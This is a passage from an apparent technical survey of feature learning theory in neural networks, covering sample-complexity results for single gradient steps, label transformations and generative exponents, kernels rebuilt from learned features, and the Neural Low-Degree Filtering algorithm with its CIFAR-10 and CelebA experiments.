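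*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) shows that smoothing the loss reduces the number of examples needed from d^{k−1} to d^{k/2}. This matches a lower bound for correlational methods, which use the labels only through averages of y times some function of x.

### A small remnant that dominates the learned feature

Quadratic hidden features have an additional problem. Let f* = h_2(p) = (p² − 1)/√2, where p = xᵀAx is spread over many directions. Since c₁ = 0, the degree-2 component of f* is about zero by the approximate Stein lemma. The next component, of degree 4, contains nearly all of f*, so one might expect Tf* to be roughly μ_4f*. If so, the network could learn p² and fit the target from it.

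However, the degree-2 component is only approximately zero. Write p = Σ_i λ_ih_2(z_i), with Σ_i λ_i² = 1. As before, the squares h_2(z_i)² leave a quadratic part, which for large d and data on the sphere is close to

2 Σ_i (λ_i² − 1/d) h_2(z_i).

For a typical random symmetric matrix, the remnant has length about 2/√d, or 0.2 at d = 100. T multiplies the remnant by μ_2 and the full-size degree-4 part by μ_4, so their contributions to Tf* are of order d^{−5/2} and d^{−4}, respectively. With ReLU neurons at d = 100, these contributions are 3.1×10⁻⁶ and 1.5×10⁻⁹, so the remnant's is about 2,000 times larger.

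The remnant's matrix is proportional to A² with the trace removed, so it does not preserve the signs of A's eigenvalues. For a random symmetric A, the remnant is nearly uncorrelated with p, and by the argument behind the approximate Stein lemma it is also nearly independent of p. A function of the learned feature can then explain only about 4% of the target's squared length at d = 100, however many examples the network is trained on. Nichani and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that c₁ does not shrink as d grows.

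The remnant disappears if all of A's eigenvalues have the same absolute value, because A² is then a multiple of the identity. For other matrices, one remedy is a first-layer activation function with a degree-4 term and no lower-degree terms. T then removes the remnant completely, and the learned feature is close to a multiple of p² − 1. This requires about d⁴ examples instead of d².

### A feature that loses the sign

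Even an accurate estimate of the leading term may not contain enough information. Take

f*(x) = h_2(w·x) + h_3(w·x)

and a first-layer activation function with a nonzero degree-2 coefficient. The leading term of Tf* is μ_2h_2(w·x), which is proportional to (w·x)² − 1. It has the same value for w·x = 1.5 and w·x = −1.5, whereas h_3 has opposite values there. Every function of the leading term is even in w·x, so none of them, smooth or not, can recover any part of h_3. The best prediction is h_2(w·x), which leaves half of the target's squared length unexplained.

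ReLU without offsets has no cubic eigenvalue, so nothing else of degree 3 reaches the learned feature. A random offset adds a cubic term, but this hardly helps. With the offset used earlier, at d = 100, the learned feature is proportional to about h_2(t) + h_3(t)/300, where t = w·x. This curve is still very close to a parabola, so each value it takes corresponds to two values of t that are nearly negatives of each other. This pairing fails only when |t| is in the hundreds, which practically never happens for a standard Gaussian variable.

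Wang and colleagues' approach of taking many steps in the first stage would bring h_3 up to its full size, at a cost of order d³ examples. Changing the labels is cheaper. Suppose the first stage uses y² in place of y. The recurrence zh_2 = √3h_3 + √2h_1 gives

E[zy²] = 2E[zh_2(z)h_3(z)] = 2√3.

The squared label therefore has a nonzero average slope, and a first layer with σ(z) = z learns a multiple of w·x. The second stage can then fit h_2 + h_3 to the original labels. At d = 100, subtracting the mean from y² and using 25,000 examples gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the learned feature and w·x. So many examples are needed mainly because y² takes large values, with a variance of 290. Kernel regression needs about d³ examples, so its disadvantage relative to the two-stage method grows as d².

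### Several hidden features

Now suppose that the target depends on r quadratic features, f* = g(p_1(x), …, p_r(x)). After a step from zero weights, every middle neuron receives the same function Tf* up to sign. Its degree-2 part is approximately the combination Σ_i E[∂g/∂z_i] p_i, with the average taken over independent standard Gaussians z_i. For example, if

f* = p_1 + h_2(p_1) + h_2(p_2),

the learned feature is close to a multiple of p_1. The second stage can fit the first two terms but not the third, so a third of the squared length remains unexplained.

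Fu and colleagues solve this problem by changing the middle layer in two ways. Each middle neuron starts at small random weights w_j = εω_j, where ω_j is a standard Gaussian vector, and its activation function σ₁ is t² for |t| < 1 and 2|t| − 1 beyond that. Near zero, σ₁′(t) = 2t, so the gradient contains the factor 2εω_j·h(x_i) as well as y_ih(x_i). A penalty on the middle weights cancels their starting values. After one step, the new weights are

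w_j = (a_jη/m) Rω_j, with R = (1/n) Σ_i y_i h(x_i)h(x_i)ᵀ.

R is the sample version of the label-weighted operator. The same R multiplies a different random vector in each neuron, so different neurons can learn different features.

To see what R contains, let the first layer's activation function be quadratic, so that h(x) lists quadratic functions of x. If the p_i are jointly close to Gaussian and g has mean zero, applying Stein's lemma twice gives

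E[f*p_ip_j] ≈ E[∂²g/∂z_i∂z_j].

These second derivatives form the average Hessian of g. A quadratic function u uncorrelated with all the p_i is nearly independent of the features, so E[f*p_iu] and E[f*u²] are close to zero. R therefore acts almost entirely within the r-dimensional space that the features span. If the average Hessian is invertible, the range of R covers that whole space, and each middle neuron receives a different random combination of p_1, …, p_r. The second stage is then a random feature model with r inputs instead of d.

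The label-weighted operator also avoids the problem with h_2(p). On quadratic functions of length one, a degree-2 remnant of length d^{−1/2} changes the operator by at most order d^{−1/2}, while the entry for p is about √2. Both parts enter R through a product of two quadratic functions, so they no longer have the separate weights d^{−2} and d^{−4}.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The features must average to zero, be orthogonal, and have length one. Each must be spread over many directions, so that its matrix has no eigenvalue much larger than 1/√d.
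- The degree-2 part of the target must have length at most of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors and powers of r, and the target must average to zero. In the example above, this means subtracting p_1 from the labels first.
- The outer function must be a polynomial of fixed degree q with a well-conditioned average Hessian, whose smallest eigenvalue is at least of order 1/√r. The target h_2(p_2) alone would fail with r = 2, since its average Hessian says nothing about p_1.

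Under these conditions, about d⁴ examples are enough to recover the space of features. Kernel regression needs about d^{2q}, which is a higher power of d only when q ≥ 3. For a quadratic outer function such as p_1² + … + p_r², both exponents are 4.

Once the network has learned the features, it can reuse them to learn any other polynomial of degree q in the same features. The number of examples the second stage needs for this depends on r and q but on no power of d. This transfer result is useful even for q = 2, where the first stage has no advantage over kernel regression.

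The theorem's bounds are far from practical. The bound on the average absolute error includes a term of order r^{q+2}/d^{1/6}, which does not shrink with more data or more neurons. With three features and a quartic outer function, ignoring constants, this term falls below 1 only when d exceeds 10¹⁷. The theorem also requires at least d⁶ first-layer neurons. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrected this figure from d⁴ in the published version.

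Much smaller networks worked in experiments. Fu and colleagues used 20,000 first-layer neurons to learn a sum of the fourth powers of three features, with d = 8, 16 and 32. Their method had lower test error than a random feature model in every dimension, and its error curves for the different dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against log n/log d. At d = 16, the correlation between true and reconstructed features improved as n rose from d² to d⁴, and was high for all three features at n = d⁴. After a first stage on a sum of squares, the same network learned sums of fourth, sixth and eighth powers.

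These tests are stronger evidence for the method than for the exponent. The largest sample had 65,536 examples, which is d⁴ at d = 16 but only d^{3.2} at d = 32. Each feature's matrix also had eigenvalues of equal absolute value, which made the quadratic remnant exactly zero, so the experiments did not test whether the method works when the remnant is nonzero.

The fourth power comes from comparing the signal with the sampling error. There are N ≈ d²/2 independent quadratic functions. With one coordinate for each function, a random starting vector has length √N but a component of only about 1 along each feature. Multiplying it by R produces a signal of order 1 and a sampling error of length about N/√n, so n must exceed about N², which is of order d⁴. The leading eigenvectors of R have an error of only about √(N/n), which suggests that order d² examples could be enough for a method that applies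 R repeatedly. Fu and colleagues argue that d⁴ is nearly optimal for a single gradient step and leave open whether more steps can reach d².

### Transforming labels and reusing data

Squaring the labels worked for h_2 + h_3 because transforming the label can change the information exponent. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which knowing y changes the average of h_k(z). It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. For instance, h_3 has information exponent 3, but E[zh_3(z)³] is about 22, so cubing the label reduces the information exponent to 1.

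Ordinary training can perform such transformations without anyone changing the loss. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one neuron σ(u·x) that starts at u = 0 and takes two steps on the same example. Considering only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step gives u = ησ′(0)yx, and the second adds

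ηyσ′(ησ′(0)|x|²y)x.

Since |x|² is about d, a step size of order 1/d makes the argument of σ′ comparable to y. The second step therefore multiplies x by a nonlinear function of the label, whose Taylor series contains y², y³ and so on. If the second step used a new example x′, x·x′ would replace |x|². It is only of order √d, so the nonlinear terms would be much weaker.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect with a ReLU neuron, d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. For an h_3 target, two steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with w, while steps on fresh batches produced none. For h_4, neither method worked within a fixed number of steps, because no transformation of an even function has a linear part. Lee and colleagues allow the number of steps to grow with d, and prove that a two-layer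 network trained one layer at a time on reused data learns any polynomial of w·x, including even ones, from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

The table compares the number of examples for several outer functions, leaving out logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the rate of an algorithm by Damian and colleagues that transforms the labels explicitly.

| Outer function | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Each example used once | Reused data | Explicit label transformation |
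|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | 1 | d | d | d |
| h_2 + h_3 | 2 | 1 | d | d | d |
| h_3 | 3 | 1 | d² | d | d |
| h_4 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d | d |
| z²e^{−z²} | 4 | 4 | d³ | d³ | d² |

The second row shows that h_2 + h_3 is difficult mainly because the first layer is frozen. A network that trains its inner weights can find w up to sign, and with suitable offsets, its output weights can then fit both even and odd functions of w·x.

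Reusing data helps only if the steps are large enough. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that as the learning rate of the first step on each batch shrinks, the number of examples needed returns to what it is when each example is used once. It also shows that updating the output weight first, with a large learning rate, produces a nonlinear label term without reusing data. The output weight then contains y, so the next gradient for the inner weights contains y². This brings the number of examples needed close to d when the square of the outer function has information exponent 1 or 2, as it does for h_3.

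These theorems concern linear hidden features, but the approximate Stein lemma suggests that the same transformations should help when the hidden feature p is a spread-out quadratic, since p is then nearly Gaussian. For h_3(p), cubing the labels would restore a leading term proportional to p. For h_2(p), the transformed label is always even in p, so its average slope remains zero and the network needs the label-weighted operator or some other source of degree-4 information.

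Some functions remain difficult to learn under any transformation of the labels. One example is z²e^{−z²}, where each label below the maximum comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, the probabilities of these values are inversely proportional to their distances from 1, so the average of z² is exactly 1 for every label. No transformation can therefore produce a degree-2 part, and symmetry rules out degrees 1 and 3. Damian and colleagues prove that a broad class of efficient algorithms, those that use only noisy averages of functions of x and y, need about d^{k/2} examples when the generative exponent is k. Here k = 4, so they need about d² examples, whereas an exhaustive search over directions needs only about d. Damian and colleagues also construct smooth functions with any generative exponent, so this gap can be arbitrarily large.

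*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that even when a function has a low generative exponent, strong label noise can make efficient algorithms need far more examples than would contain enough information to learn it. It attributes the difficulty of telling several features apart to the same mechanism. The label-weighted operator can also fail to separate features. If the target applies the same function to each feature and adds the results, the average Hessian is a multiple of the identity on the space the features span. All the features then have the same eigenvalue, so the operator identifies that space but not the individual features.

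## Building new kernels from learned features

Training the inner weights changes the distribution of the directions v. The random feature kernel is an average over those directions, so it changes too, and so do the eigenvalues of its integral operator. A function that was hard to learn under the original kernel can become easy to learn under the new one.

### One large gradient step

Consider a two-layer network whose output weights a_j are so small that it initially outputs almost zero. A gradient step of size η adds to each v_j the vector

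(2ηa_j/n) Σ_i y_i σ′(v_j·x_i) x_i.

For ReLU neurons, σ′(v_j·x_i) is 1 for about half of the inputs and 0 for the others. Replacing it with its average of ½ leaves ηa_j · (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, which points along the same line for every neuron. The omitted part differs between neurons, and it is comparatively small if n is well above d and the average of yx is not zero. Let u be the shared direction, rescaled to length one. After the step, the weights are approximately

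v_j + s_j u,

where s_j is proportional to ηa_j. For Gaussian inputs and a target g(w·x) with nonzero average slope, Stein's lemma shows that u is close to w or −w. The new kernel is

K₁(x,x′) = E_{v,s}[σ(v·x + s u·x) σ(v·x′ + s u·x′)].

Suppose v and s are independent Gaussians, v has a typical length of one, and s has standard deviation θ. Then v + su is also Gaussian, with variance 1/d + θ² along u and 1/d in every perpendicular direction. By the rule for weights with unequal variances, K₁ is the old kernel applied to inputs stretched along u by a factor of √(1 + dθ²).

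In high dimension, this stretch is large even if each neuron moves by less than its own length. At d = 100 and θ = 0.49, the variance along u rises about 25-fold, so u accounts for 20% of the total variance. If we rescale the variances to add up to 1, the approximate eigenvalue formula of Karkada and colleagues gives h_2(u·x) an eigenvalue 400 times larger than before, and h_4(u·x) one 160,000 times larger. By the learning-curve formula, kernel regression on 1,000 fresh examples would now learn about three quarters of the coefficient of h_4(u·x), instead of almost none. The eigenvalue of h_3(u·x) is still zero, as it is for ReLU neurons without offsets, whatever their directions.

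Jimmy Ba and colleagues analysed this step in 2022, with n, d and the number of neurons m growing in proportion. They proved that if each neuron moves by only about 1/√m of its length, the new kernel is better than the old one but cannot beat the best linear function of x. If each neuron moves by an amount comparable to its length, the new kernel can outperform a wide range of fixed kernels on some targets of the form g(w·x).

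For step sizes in between, the nonlinear features appear one at a time. With t = u·x, the average of the output σ(v·x + st) over v contains terms proportional to st, s²t² and so on. Over n inputs and about as many neurons, the k-th term forms a matrix of norm about s^k n, while the random part of the feature matrix has norm about √n, so the term stands out once s exceeds n^{−1/(2k)}, if its coefficient is nonzero. For n = 10,000, the thresholds for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.22. Behrad Moniri and colleagues proved in 2023 that a step size that grows with the sample size produces several such components, each carrying one polynomial feature, and that these components determine the change in test error.

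### A kernel with fewer input dimensions

When the target depends on many directions, longer training can find the whole subspace they span. In the targets g(h(x)) of *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, the hidden feature h applies one polynomial P to each of d^ε orthogonal linear combinations z = W*x and adds up the results. Once the first layer has found these combinations, its weights point in nearly uniform random directions within the subspace that the rows of W* span. The kernel is then an ordinary random feature kernel on z, which has d^ε coordinates instead of d. This is why, as stated earlier, it takes only about d^{1+ε} examples to find z and then d^{kε} to learn a degree-k function of it.

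In the paper's worked example, g = tanh, ε = ½ and P is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials. The table gives the expected number of examples for each part of this target.

| Network | Quadratic part | Cubic part | Degree-6 part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d² | d³ | d⁶ |
| Two layers, both trained | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d³ |
| Three layers, all trained | d^1.5 | d^1.5 | d^1.5 |

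The two-layer network changes its kernel once and must then learn each degree in z separately. The three-layer network also learns h, so the rest of the task is fitting a curve in one variable.

These counts come from a heuristic argument, and the paper's theorem covers a narrower case. The theorem requires g to have a nonzero average slope and P to have a degree-2 part. For a cubic P, it also requires g to have no Hermite components of degree 2 or 3, a condition the paper describes as technical and which excludes tanh. The second-layer update must also use the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Without this inverse, the count for learning h rises from d^{kε} to d^{2kε}, which is d³ in the example.

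Simulations with ordinary mini-batch training agree with the heuristic for a similar tanh target. Kernel regression began to beat a constant prediction at about d²/2 examples, and the two-layer network did so at about d^1.5. A three-layer network, trained one layer at a time, started to learn at about the same number of examples as the two-layer network and reached a lower error than the theory allows for two layers.

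### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Neural Low-Degree Filtering, or Neural LoFi, turns this process into an explicit algorithm. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proposes it as a simplified model of how deep networks acquire features early in training. The algorithm starts from z_0(x) = x and labels with mean zero, and it builds layer ℓ in four steps:

1. Compute the average û of y z_{ℓ−1}(x) over the training data, and the label-weighted operator Ĉ, the average of y z_{ℓ−1}(x)z_{ℓ−1}(x)ᵀ.
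2. Keep the direction of û and the k eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest absolute eigenvalues.
3. Project z_{ℓ−1}(x) onto these directions to get a short list of learned features, g_ℓ(x).
4. Pass g_ℓ(x) through p new random neurons to get z_ℓ(x) = σ(Rg_ℓ(x))/√p, where R is a random matrix.

After the last layer, ridge or logistic regression fits the labels. No step uses backpropagation, the procedure that carries errors from the output back through the layers.

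Ĉ can keep information that the leading term of Tf* loses. For the target h_2(w·x) + h_3(w·x), that leading term does not depend on the sign of w·x. With z_0(x) = x and unlimited data, however, the label-weighted operator is √2 wwᵀ, whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is w. The learned feature is therefore w·x or −w·x, and either one distinguishes positive from negative values of w·x. New random neurons with offsets can fit both parts of the target from this feature.

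As the number of new neurons grows, their average product converges to

K_ℓ(x,x′) = E_r[σ(r·g_ℓ(x)) σ(r·g_ℓ(x′))].

K_ℓ is the random feature kernel with g_ℓ(x) in place of x, so all the formulas for K in terms of lengths and angles still apply. Two inputs that differ only in directions the filter has discarded are identical under K_ℓ. The activation function can stay the same throughout, but the kernel now depends on the labels through g_ℓ.

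The selected features can also be described in terms of the previous kernel. Like Tf*, the feature from û has the largest average product with the labels among functions of the same kernel norm. The leading eigenvector of Ĉ gives the function φ of kernel norm 1 with the largest absolute average of yφ(x)², and each further eigenvector gives the function that maximizes the same quantity among those orthogonal to the functions already chosen. The features can therefore be computed from the eigenvectors of H^{1/2}YH^{1/2}/n, without any random neurons, where H is the previous layer's kernel matrix and Y is the diagonal matrix of labels.

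This connects to gradient descent through the early update from very small weights described earlier, in which each neuron's weight vector w_j moves along û and also changes at a rate c_jĈw_j. If the second change continued for a time t, it would multiply the component of w_j along an eigenvector of Ĉ with eigenvalue λ by e^{c_jλt}. The coefficient c_j is positive for some neurons and negative for others, so across the neurons, components along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues of either sign would grow most.

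The proof covers only the start of this process, until the weights have moved by about their initial length, α. By then, û has contributed a change of order α, but Ĉ has contributed only a change of order α². The claim that the leading eigenvectors are selected is therefore an extrapolation of the theorem. The proof also requires each layer to have much smaller initial weights than the one before, and it assumes that σ has three bounded derivatives, which excludes the ReLU neurons used in the experiments.

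Another argument for neglecting higher-order terms does not require such small weights. If the current features have about M degrees of freedom, a random starting direction typically has a squared overlap of about M^{−k} with a given degree-k pattern in the labels. In the paper's measurements on photographs, for the raw pixels and three successive layers, these overlaps shrank as the degree increased.

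### When a feature rises above the noise

With a finite sample, even random labels give Ĉ some large eigenvalues. A real feature appears among the leading eigenvectors only if its correlation with the labels exceeds the largest correlation that sampling noise produces. Let ρ_k be the absolute average of yφ_k(x)² over the whole data distribution, where φ_k is the k-th feature. Let λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the previous kernel's integral operator after removing the features already found. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proves that, up to constants and logarithms, the noise is at most

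r √(D(r)/n), with D(r) = Σ_j λ_j/(λ_j + r).

D(r) is the effective dimension, which roughly counts the eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above r. It is the same sum that gives the total learnability in kernel regression when κ = r. The paper sets r to the value, no larger than λ_1, that maximizes r√D(r), and predicts that φ_k appears at about

n_k = r²D(r)/ρ_k²

examples.

This formula can be simplified. Every term r²λ_j/(λ_j + r) increases with r, so the maximum is always at r = λ_1. Each denominator then lies between λ_1 and 2λ_1, so n_k is between half and all of

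λ_1(λ_1 + λ_2 + …)/ρ_k².

Since the eigenvalues of the full operator sum to a constant, learning the first feature requires on the order of ‖T‖/ρ_1² examples, which is similar to the bound ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² for learning Tf*. For a given kernel, halving a feature's correlation with the labels quadruples the number of examples required to learn it.

For Gaussian inputs and the kernel x·x′, all d eigenvalues are 1. The target h_2(w·x) has ρ_1 = √2, so the formula gives d/4 examples. The constant is unreliable, but the order d agrees with the number of examples known to be needed to learn this target with trained inner weights. For h_3(w·x), both û and Ĉ are zero apart from sampling noise, so there is no signal for a filter applied directly to x, however many examples are used. Transforming the labels first can restore the signal, as it does for gradient descent.

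The noise bound assumes that the labels and the kernel are bounded, and that no combination of eigenfunctions is tiny for most inputs and enormous for a few. Because it is an upper bound, it gives a number of examples that should be enough for a feature to appear, but the feature may appear with fewer.

### Gains from further layers

The criterion explains why Tabanelli and colleagues predict that their quartic target, with d^ε quadratic intermediate features, requires d^{2+ε} examples. There are about d²/2 quadratic functions of x, and if the kernel contains only these, they all have about the same eigenvalue. The squared eigenvalues of the matrix that combines the d^ε intermediate features sum to about one, so a typical eigenvalue of this matrix is about d^{−ε/2}. A feature's correlation with the label, relative to the kernel's eigenvalue, is typically also about d^{−ε/2}. Dividing d²/2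 by the square of this relative correlation gives d^{2+ε}/2.

As with a single gradient step, reaching this count requires neurons without a constant or linear part. For plain ReLU at d = 100 with ten intermediate features, the same formula gives more than a billion examples, because λ_1 comes from the constant function while ρ_k is proportional to the much smaller quadratic eigenvalue. Subtracting the constant and linear parts of ReLU reduces this to about 25,000.

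*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* used these modified ReLU neurons to test the prediction for ε = ½ and a tanh outer function. The first layer had 20,000 to 50,000 random neurons, in place of the exact quadratic polynomials that Tabanelli and colleagues supply to the algorithm, and d ranged from 80 to 140. The test error fell near n = d^{2.5}, and the overlap between the recovered and true intermediate features rose sharply at the same point. At d = 100 and n = d³, the ten eigenvalues belonging to the ten features were clearly separated from the rest. The algorithm took the number of features to keep as an input, so the experiment did not test whether it could determine that number from the data.

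The theory behind this experiment is incomplete. The September 2026 version of the paper extends a theorem of Tabanelli and colleagues to random neurons, for ε below 1/2. In their November revision, they prove that theorem only for ε below 1/3, because a larger number of features is not close enough to jointly Gaussian. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, randomly drawn features, and an outer function with bounded slope and a nonzero average slope. Slightly more than d^{2ε} examples would be enough for the next layer if the true intermediate features were known, but the corresponding result for estimated features is a conjecture. Tabanelli and colleagues ran experiments up to ε = 1, where the predicted count is d³, and the leading eigenvectors still aligned with the true features.

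Each further layer can reduce the dimension again. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* considers targets in which d^{ε₁} linear combinations of x feed into d^{ε₂} polynomials of degree k, with ε₂ below ε₁, and these feed into a single polynomial of degree k′. Learning the three stages is expected to take d^{1+ε₁}, d^{kε₁+ε₂} and d^{k′ε₂} examples, respectively. With ε₁ = ½, ε₂ = ¼ and k = k′ = 2, these become d^{1.5}, d^{1.25} and d^{0.5}, so finding the linear combinations takes the most examples. At d = 10,000, it takes about a million, compared with 10¹⁶ for a fixed kernel on the resulting quartic function. For such deeper targets, the paper proves only that a single update can recover the last feature if the layers below already supply its inputs exactly.

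Recursive Feature Machines, an earlier method, also rebuild a kernel from the labels. They fit kernel regression, average the outer product of the predictor's gradient with itself, use this average to stretch the inputs, and repeat. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* compares the two methods on a quadratic function of a few directions in Gaussian data. With far fewer than d² examples, the gradient matrix of Recursive Feature Machines has almost none of its trace in the correct subspace. Neural LoFi recovers that subspace with slightly more than d log d examples.

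The advantage comes mainly from discarding weak eigenvectors. In this example, the quadratic function fitted by kernel regression has nearly the same matrix as the label-weighted operator, up to scale. That matrix has about d²/2 noisy entries, but the noise is spread over so many directions that the leading eigenvectors are still accurate. A Recursive Feature Machine that kept only the leading eigenvectors of its gradient matrix might therefore do much better than the one in the comparison.

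### Tests on photographs

The main tests on real data use CIFAR-10 to distinguish animals from vehicles. A three-layer, fully connected Neural LoFi model had lower test error than both ridge regression and a three-layer random feature model across a range of sample sizes. Part of this advantage may come from tuning, since *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* searched a grid for the best number of features to keep in each of the first two layers. Keeping all of them would give almost the same model as the random feature network.

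The best number of features was often well below the maximum, as the noise criterion predicts. Keeping too few features lost useful information, and keeping too many let in directions that were indistinguishable from noise in the sample. The best number stayed the same or increased with more data. The infinite-width version, which uses kernels instead of random neurons, showed the same pattern, so randomness in the neurons does not explain it.

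The comparison between Neural LoFi and gradient descent used fully connected and convolutional networks of matched size, with 100 to 50,000 training images. Neural LoFi matched or beat gradient descent on small samples, and on larger ones it beat networks stopped early in training. Gradient descent did better with enough data and training, and it overtook Neural LoFi sooner when all layers were trained together than when they were trained one at a time. The learning rate for gradient descent was set by a fixed formula, not tuned for each sample size, so the comparison may understate how well gradient descent can do.

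The paper also compared the features directly, because two methods can have similar test errors without learning the same features. It took the eight strongest directions in each layer of a four-layer network and measured how much of the resulting features lay in the span of Neural LoFi's features. When the layers were trained one after another, the overlap rose in the layer being trained and stayed roughly constant in the layers already trained. When all the layers were trained together, the overlap did not follow such a clean sequence. These results support Neural LoFi as a model of early, layer-by-layer training more than as a model of ordinary training.

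The most direct test of the noise criterion compared predicted and observed thresholds for eight eigenvectors. The paper computed reference eigenvectors from 60,000 images, then repeated the calculation on 100 random subsamples at each of several smaller sizes, keeping the random neurons fixed. For each eigenvector, it plotted the squared overlap between the subsample and reference versions. The overlaps rose sharply near the predicted thresholds and in roughly the predicted order.

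This is good evidence for the order of magnitude, but the paper calls the bound qualitative and not tight. The thresholds come from the same 60,000 images as the reference eigenvectors, so the method explains when features appear but does not predict their appearance from a small sample. The largest subsamples also share many images with the reference set, which pushes the overlap towards one. In the convolutional version of the test, the paper sorted both the thresholds and the overlaps before matching them, so that version cannot show whether each feature appears at its predicted size.

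For convolutional networks, Ĉ averages over positions in the image as well as over images, which gives filters that apply at every position. The leading first-layer filter responded to colour, and later ones resembled the edge detectors that trained networks usually develop. One feature responded to edges in general at the first layer but only to more structured patterns in deeper layers. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the important pixels moved towards the cheeks over successive layers for the label "high cheekbones" and stayed around the mouth and jaw for "smiling".

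*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* uses these experiments to illustrate a mechanism and does not propose the algorithm as a competitor to backpropagation. The algorithm trains each layer in one pass over the data and never revises it, whereas gradient descent can correct early features after later ones have formed. The filter uses only û and Ĉ, so it also misses patterns that first appear at third order. Finding those would require computing the leading directions of a three-dimensional array instead of a matrix, which can be much harder.
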